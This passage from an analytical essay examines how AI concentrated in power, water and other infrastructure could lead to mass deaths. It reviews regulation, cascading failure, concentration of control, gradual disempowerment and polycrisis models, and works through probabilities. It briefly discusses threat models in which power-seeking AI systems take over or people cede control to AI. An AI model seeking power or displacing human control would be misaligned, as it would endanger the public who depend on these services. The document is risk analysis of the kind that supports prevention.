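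Buying from several suppliers gives up some of the savings that draw companies to a shared platform. It is worth this only if separate controllers pass the break-even test described earlier and the suppliers' software really is different. Shelby proposes that firms rank each use of AI by how critical it is and how easily they could replace it. They could then spend most on the components that are critical and hard to replace.

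To run alone, a region needs its own power stations, controls and staff. But permanent isolation has dangers too. In 2021, weak links to other grids limited how much power Texas could import. A region is safer if it stays connected in normal times, disconnects when a failure is spreading and reconnects when it needs help.

Releasing updates in stages takes time. Suppose a supplier sends an update to 1 per cent of sites, then to 10, 50 and 100 per cent, waiting two days between stages. If the update has a flaw that shows up within two days, 99 per cent of sites escape it. But if the update closes a security hole, half the sites stay exposed for six days, and attackers can study the update to find out what it fixes. Suppliers may therefore have to release urgent security fixes faster and accept a greater risk of a bad update.

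Stocks of food and medicine help regardless of what caused the failure. Switzerland requires companies to hold several months' supply of staple foods, fuels and important medicines, which costs very roughly 12 francs per person a year. But stocks cannot replace running water, and some medicines expire quickly or need refrigeration. Stocks also have to be close to the people who need them in case transport fails.

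Competition discourages all this spending, because a company that pays for a fallback has higher costs than its rivals, while much of the benefit goes to the public. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a country's strategy for competing in AI.

Pendleton and colleagues want the United States to act now on the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, because they expect that removing AI later will be difficult and prohibitively expensive. Their recommendations, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December 2026, apply established ways of managing the risks of new technology. They are meant for all branches of federal and state government, businesses and non-governmental bodies. Pendleton and colleagues also think that the current wave of investment in AI can cover the extra cost.

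Their argument about timing is persuasive for manual fallback, which is much cheaper to keep than to rebuild, but less so for protections tied to a particular kind of AI, because these could be obsolete within a few years.

### Which laws reach concentration

Shelby divides the existing rules into rules about whether an AI system is trustworthy and rules about whether a service would keep running without it. A company could use an accurate, fair and well-documented model and still be unable to keep operating if the model's only supplier failed.

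| Rules | What they cover | Do they reach concentration? |
|---|---|---|
| UK regime for critical third parties | Suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to finance | Yes, but only in finance |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and their critical technology suppliers | Yes, but only in finance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Individual AI systems, including some used in infrastructure | No |
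| EU AI Act, systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models | Partly, one model at a time |

A 2023 UK law lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators published the detailed rules in November 2024. As of July 2026, according to Shelby, commentators expected the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers.

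Since January 2025, DORA has required financial firms to test their systems, report serious incidents and manage their dependence on suppliers. It also lets European supervisors oversee the most critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 of these, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Water companies and hospitals that use the same clouds may benefit indirectly, but neither regime directly protects the water supply or health care.

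Once the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, the people overseeing an AI safety component in a water, gas or electricity supply must be able to stop it safely. The Act does much less to ensure that water keeps flowing after the component is stopped. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires operators to plan for continuity, but it sets no limit on how many of them may rely on one AI supplier, so a thousand water companies could lawfully buy the same approved controller.

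For general-purpose models, the Act presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hacker and colleagues object that this threshold could miss a smaller AI system embedded deep in critical infrastructure, while catching a huge model that few institutions rely on. Officials can also consider how many businesses use a model, but the legal definition is still tied to the most advanced models.

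Hacker and colleagues think the EU's Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better. It places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however simple their technology. A similar threshold for infrastructure could be based on the number of people whose water or electricity depends on one AI system.

Laws of both kinds usually assume that a company understands and controls the technology it uses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption fails when several firms build an AI agent together, because none of them fully understands how it works. The paper argues that regulation should cover the whole supply chain. Otherwise, a water company could buy an agent that one firm had built on another firm's model and not know which failures its staff should practise for.

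## How the arguments compare and combine

The three main arguments involve different routes to mass deaths, so manual fallback, rival suppliers and food stocks protect people from some much better than from others. A trained crew can restart a city's pumps after a software failure, but it can do little if the government has ordered the pumps to stop and posted guards outside.

| | Cascading failure | Concentration of control | Gradual disempowerment |
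|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An error, an attack or bad weather | A decision by the people in charge, or a rule they refuse to correct | None in particular; firms and governments keep replacing people with AI |
| Who or what holds control | Many separate operators | A few people, a firm, a government or an AI system | People on paper, but more and more often AI in practice |
| Speed | Services fail within seconds to days | An order takes minutes, but a famine takes months or years | Years to decades |
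| Does anything malfunction? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Best-supported step | One fault can stop many services, and long outages kill | People who controlled food have let millions starve | Competition pushes firms to hand work to AI |
| Weakest step | Services stay down for weeks in many countries at once | AI replaces the people who might refuse an order, and the ruler lets huge numbers die | People who have lost influence also lose food and shelter |
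| Largest death toll the argument supports | Thousands from recorded outages; millions if several large countries lose services for weeks | Tens of millions, as in China's famine, which happened without AI | In theory everyone, but no known deaths so far |

A safety test that measures only reliability would miss dangers that involve no malfunction. A controller that works 99.99 per cent of the time is out of action for about 53 minutes a year, and it could reach that figure while carrying out an order to cut off one district.

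Lawful orders can also lead to mass deaths. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts crises of concentrated power by whether someone intends the outcome, whether they have the authority to use AI in that way, and whether the AI acts without human approval. China's government had the authority to set grain quotas and presumably didn't intend to cause a famine. A planner who prepared only for coups would be unprepared for a disaster of that kind.

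The death tolls in the table are based on very different kinds of evidence. Researchers have measured deaths in outages, though never in one that covered several large countries for weeks. The deaths in China were real, but we can't infer from them what AI would add. The argument for gradual disempowerment relies only on reasoning, which is a weak basis for a forecast. The lack of observed deaths isn't a reason to dismiss it, though, because a process that takes decades might not have killed anyone yet.

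### Assumptions that conflict

In a cascade, people die because machines stop working. Gradual disempowerment kills people through machines that keep running and take the land and energy people need. The two can't both happen at full strength at once, because a worldwide blackout would also shut down the data centres that were pricing people out of food. But they could happen one after the other. People might spend decades losing the skills to run their own services and then lose the machines as well. Christiano's correlated automation failure follows roughly this order.

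The arguments also conflict over whether a single actor could dominate the world. Bales assumes that no actor will be able to do as it likes if everyone else unites against it. By this standard, even the United States after the Cold War did not dominate the world. Only the largest version of the argument from seized power needs such an actor. Under Bales's assumption, a dictator could still starve one country, but could not expect to get away with cutting off the water in fifty.

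Bales applies this assumption only to the starting point. One of the outcomes in the same paper is extreme concentration of power, which could develop later as the people with the best AI gained more and more power. The disagreement is therefore about whether somebody seizes worldwide power early or after a series of crises has made it easier to seize.

Cascading failures do most damage where governments are too weak to organise repairs, but a ruler needs a strong state to control everyone's food and electricity. Bales suggests that both conditions could occur, in different countries or at different times. For instance, a government that failed to cope with a long blackout might fall in a coup to a regime that used AI to control people far more tightly.

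### Remedies that conflict

Having many independent suppliers makes common-mode failure less likely, but it makes dangerous uses of AI harder to police. With 60 inspections a year, a regulator could inspect each of five suppliers every month, but each of a hundred only once every 20 months. If one of the hundred refused a request as too dangerous, the customer could also try the other 99.

Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI development, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, and separate bodies that would watch particular sectors for smaller harms that were building up and share what they found. This arrangement would allow close control of a few powerful models alongside thousands of independent control rooms. It would help much less with common-mode failure if all those control rooms ran on the same few models.

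An emergency off switch has a similar drawback. If a government can stop a dangerous AI in every power station at once, so can anyone who steals the switch or takes over the government. Requiring several institutions to agree before anyone uses it makes abuse harder, but it also delays a shutdown when minutes may matter.

The hardest of these conflicts may be over money. Governments could tax AI and support people who had lost their wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would give the state economic power over its citizens just as they lost their economic influence on it.

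Alaska shows this on a small scale. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built from oil money. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, which fell to $1,022 a person. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. Two years later Walker abandoned a struggling campaign for re-election, and the winner had promised larger dividends. Alaskans could punish a governor for a cut because they could vote, and few of them needed the dividend to eat. People who needed such a payment to survive would be in far more danger if they had no vote.

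Paying everyone through one system would also create a new shared component. If a fault in it stopped payments to a whole country, people with no other income would soon be unable to buy food, even if the shops were full.

### Bales's polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales's model of how AI could cause one makes three claims:

1. AI will cause several different harms. The list includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, wider access to dangerous weapons, accidents, unemployment or lower wages, and concentration of wealth and power.
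2. The harms will interact, and together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined damage will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to amount to one.

The first claim is the easiest to accept, because AI is already used in cyberattacks, surveillance and disinformation. The argument depends mostly on the second, which Bales supports by arguing that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can use up money, staff and patience, as COVID-19 did in Britain, where the health service had little capacity to spare at the worst times. Rich people can pay for private hospitals and guarded homes, so they may do less to solve problems that hardly affect them. Disinformation can stop people from agreeing on what has gone wrong.

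All four arguments could apply to a single water failure. After two earlier emergencies, a government might lack the money to repair the pumps, its most influential citizens might have their own wells, and half the public might believe that the repair crews were poisoning the water.

The third claim is the weakest as an explanation of mass deaths. Bales describes three routes to catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of control to AI, and a takeover by AI systems that seek power. The first two could destroy humanity's long-term potential while leaving almost everyone alive. Bales mentions a more direct route to deaths only in a footnote, which says that weakened societies could become more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war.

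Bales also chose to look only at how things could go wrong. Bales sets aside the chance that AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, and mentions only briefly that a dramatic accident could lead to regulation that prevents other harms. This is a reasonable way to explore a danger, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which small harms wear down resilience until a modest shock causes a collapse, adds an account of timing.

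Suppose a country can absorb a shock of up to 100 units. Small harms reduce that capacity by 6 units each year, and repairs restore 4. After 35 years the country can absorb only 30 units, so a shock of 40, which it would have survived at the start, makes it collapse. If repairs restored 6 units a year, the country would not get weaker.

The hypothesis therefore holds only if damage outpaces repair for a long time. People could check this by tracking recovery times, since a society that was losing resilience should take longer to recover from similar shocks. If hospitals needed two days to recover from a one-day software outage now, and six days to recover from a similar one in 2036, that would support the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh calls for this kind of monitoring, but nobody appears to have measured such a trend for harms caused by AI.

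She illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, rival blocs have split the world economy, and convincing fakes have destroyed trust in the news. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and AI systems in hospitals and communications fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

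The trigger in this story, the loss of three continents' power grids, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the story doesn't show how much the earlier harms contributed. It also leaves out how long the blackouts last and why engineers can't end them.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is much more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows how quickly disruption can spread, but most places kept their electricity, water and food throughout, so it is weak evidence that a modern collapse would be permanent.

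The line between sudden and accumulating dangers is also not always clear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, lists concentration of power among the accumulative ones, although a coup could concentrate power in a single day.

### Testing whether harms make each other worse

Both accounts depend on harms doing more damage together than separately. Happening at the same time isn't enough, because that can make the worst years far worse without changing the average loss, as with the hundred regions that shared one controller. If two disasters would each kill 1,000 people alone, the average rises only if they kill more than 2,000 together. Sienicki and Sienicki prove more generally that average losses add up, however closely the events are linked, unless one event changes the damage that another does.

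A test of whether two harms compound needs to compare four situations: neither harm, only the first, only the second, and both. For example, *Non optimal temperatures and chronic cardiovascular diseases*, a medical review, reports that deaths in California rose by 6.1 per cent on days with only extreme heat, 5.0 per cent on days with only extreme fine-particle pollution, and 21.0 per cent on days with both. The separate effects add up to 11.1 per cent, so nearly half of the joint increase came from the combination.

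For essential services, the closest test is the study of Texas nursing homes described earlier, in which deaths clearly rose only in homes that lost both power and water. *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone, Gronlund and colleagues, 2023) simulated a five-day heat wave in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix, first with the power on and then with a blackout in which everyone lost power for two days and got it back over the next three. The blackout more than doubled the estimated rate of deaths from heat in all three cities. In Phoenix, where 99 per cent of homes have central air conditioning, more than half the population needed medical attention in the simulated blackout.

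A blackout in mild weather would cause no deaths from heat, so nearly all of this increase must come from the combination of blackout and heat. But the estimate comes from a simulation that assumes everyone stays at home. Cooling centres with their own generators could prevent many of those deaths.

Natural disasters give a more mixed picture. Jäger, de Ruiter and colleagues (2025), in *What can we learn about multi-hazard impacts from global disaster records?*, used a database of disasters from 2000 to 2018 to find pairs that struck overlapping areas within three months. They compared the average harm from each kind of pair with the sum of the averages for the two hazards alone. There were enough records for eight comparisons:

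- In two, the pair did more harm than the sum. Both concerned one flood following another, which killed and affected more people than two separate floods.
- In two, the pair did less harm. Floods with landslides killed fewer people than the sum, and storms with floods affected fewer.
- In four, there was no detectable difference.

The records are incomplete, and a few very large disasters pull the averages up, so some real differences may have gone unnoticed. Jäger and colleagues also looked only at immediate harm, so they would have missed much of the slow weakening that Bales and Kasirzadeh describe. Still, the results from Jäger and colleagues make it unsafe to assume that harms that coincide usually multiply.

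Two disasters together can do less harm than the sum of what each would do alone, because each might have killed the same people or destroyed the same buildings. A landslide, for example, can't destroy a house that a flood has already washed away. Evidence on the combination of heat and power cuts is also mixed. *Anticipating older populations' health risk exacerbated by compound disasters* found that the effect of heat on deaths from heart disease and strokes was much weaker in months when a hurricane had also disrupted the electricity supply.

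Societies can also learn from the first shock. The Rhine flooded Cologne in December 1993 and rose to almost the same level in January 1995, but the second flood did less than half as much damage because people had prepared. Those floods were 13 months apart, whereas the paired shocks in the disaster records struck within three months of each other. Whether a second shock is worse or milder than the first may depend largely on how much time people have to repair and prepare. Such learning also fits Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios leave out the ways people push back.

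Nobody has yet made this four-way comparison for the harms on Bales's list. Researchers could start by comparing how long hospitals take to recover from cyberattacks in places with and without a recent wave of health care disinformation.

### One scenario that uses all three arguments

Suppose power and water companies in a dozen neighbouring countries, with 400 million people between them, spend fifteen years moving their control rooms onto one supplier's AI. By the end, most of the staff who could run the equipment by hand have left. During a severe heat wave, the AI misreads unusual demand as a fault and disconnects whole regions to protect the grid. Phones, payments and pumps fail as their backups run out. One of the twelve governments, which controls the supplier, orders the engineers to restore service in its own country first.

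| Step | Evidence so far | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concentration: one supplier's AI controls power and water in twelve countries | Companies share platforms, but none has this much control over equipment | A legal limit on how many people may depend on one controller |
| 2. Trigger: the AI disconnects whole regions by mistake | Automatic equipment already disconnects customers, and AI models make the same mistakes; no AI is known to have blacked out a country | A cap on how much the AI can disconnect without approval |
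| 3. Loss of services: the failure spreads across borders and from one service to the next | Blackouts have covered whole countries and cut off phones and transport, but for hours, not weeks | Splitting the grid into islands; longer-lasting batteries and generators |
| 4. Failure of fallback: there are too few skilled crews, and the neighbours need theirs | People lose complex skills they don't practise; nobody has tested this at an AI-run utility | Regular drills; some countries using a different supplier |
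| 5. Deaths: heat, unsafe water and missed treatment kill people | Strong, from New York, Texas and Puerto Rico | Cooling centres, water deliveries and stocks of medicine |
| 6. Failure of recovery: eleven countries wait for engineers and software | Governments have put their own people first in emergencies; the rest is conjecture | Local copies of the software; binding agreements to share crews |

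The first and fourth steps draw on gradual disempowerment, since nobody decides that people should lose the ability to run their own water supply. The second and third are a cascade. The sixth needs concentrated control and has some precedent. By April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports, mostly of medical goods such as masks.

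How long the outage would have to last to kill a million people depends on how quickly deaths rise. About 11,000 people would die on an ordinary day in a population of this size. If extra deaths started at 28 per cent of that number, as in New York, and doubled every week, their total would pass one million in the sixth week. If they stayed at 28 per cent, it would take about 46 weeks. A software mistake would leave most of the equipment undamaged, so even a six-week outage would require a very poor recovery.

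### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a panel of experts estimates the chance of each step over the next 30 years. All the figures here are invented. The panel gives 30 per cent for the concentration, 50 per cent for the trigger, 20 per cent for a failure that spreads across all twelve countries, 50 per cent for the failure of fallback, 90 per cent for deaths in the thousands, and 10 per cent for an outage long enough to kill a million people. The chance of the whole chain is:

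0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.00135

That is about 1 in 740. Small disagreements change the result a lot. A second panel whose estimates were each a third lower would get about 1 in 8,400.

Shared causes make this result too low if the panel judged each step separately, without assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Suppose there is an even chance that the twelve governments prepare well or neglect the problem, and that their choice affects three of the steps:

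| Step | Governments prepare | Governments neglect it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure spreads across all twelve countries | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Fallback fails | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Outage lasts long enough to kill a million | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| All three happen | 0.01% | 5.3% | 2.7% |

The average for each step matches the panel's estimate. Multiplying these averages gives a 1 per cent chance of all three happening together, but the true figure is 2.7 per cent. This makes the chance of the whole chain about 1 in 280 instead of 1 in 740.

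Each failure is evidence that governments neglected the problem. Once the failure has spread across all twelve countries, the chance that they neglected it is 87.5 per cent, so the chance that fallback also fails is about 73 per cent rather than 50.

When several steps share a cause, people can make all of them less likely by acting on that cause. In this example, the whole chain has a chance of about 1 in 140 if the governments neglect the problem and 1 in 74,000 if they prepare. Preparing therefore makes the whole chain more than 500 times less likely, but someone who looked only at the third step would see a sevenfold reduction.

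Detailed stories can also seem more likely than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would also break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario included everything in the first and added an invasion. Combining three arguments into one scenario carries the same danger, because each added detail can make the scenario more convincing even though it lowers the probability that the whole scenario will happen.

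The total risk of a million deaths is still higher than the risk from any one scenario, since a cyberattack or a war could start a similar chain of events. But adding the scenarios' probabilities can count the same future twice. If two scenarios each have a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 2 per cent if they never occur together and 1 per cent if they always do. Both are more likely in futures where governments neglect their fallbacks, so the total would lie between these figures.
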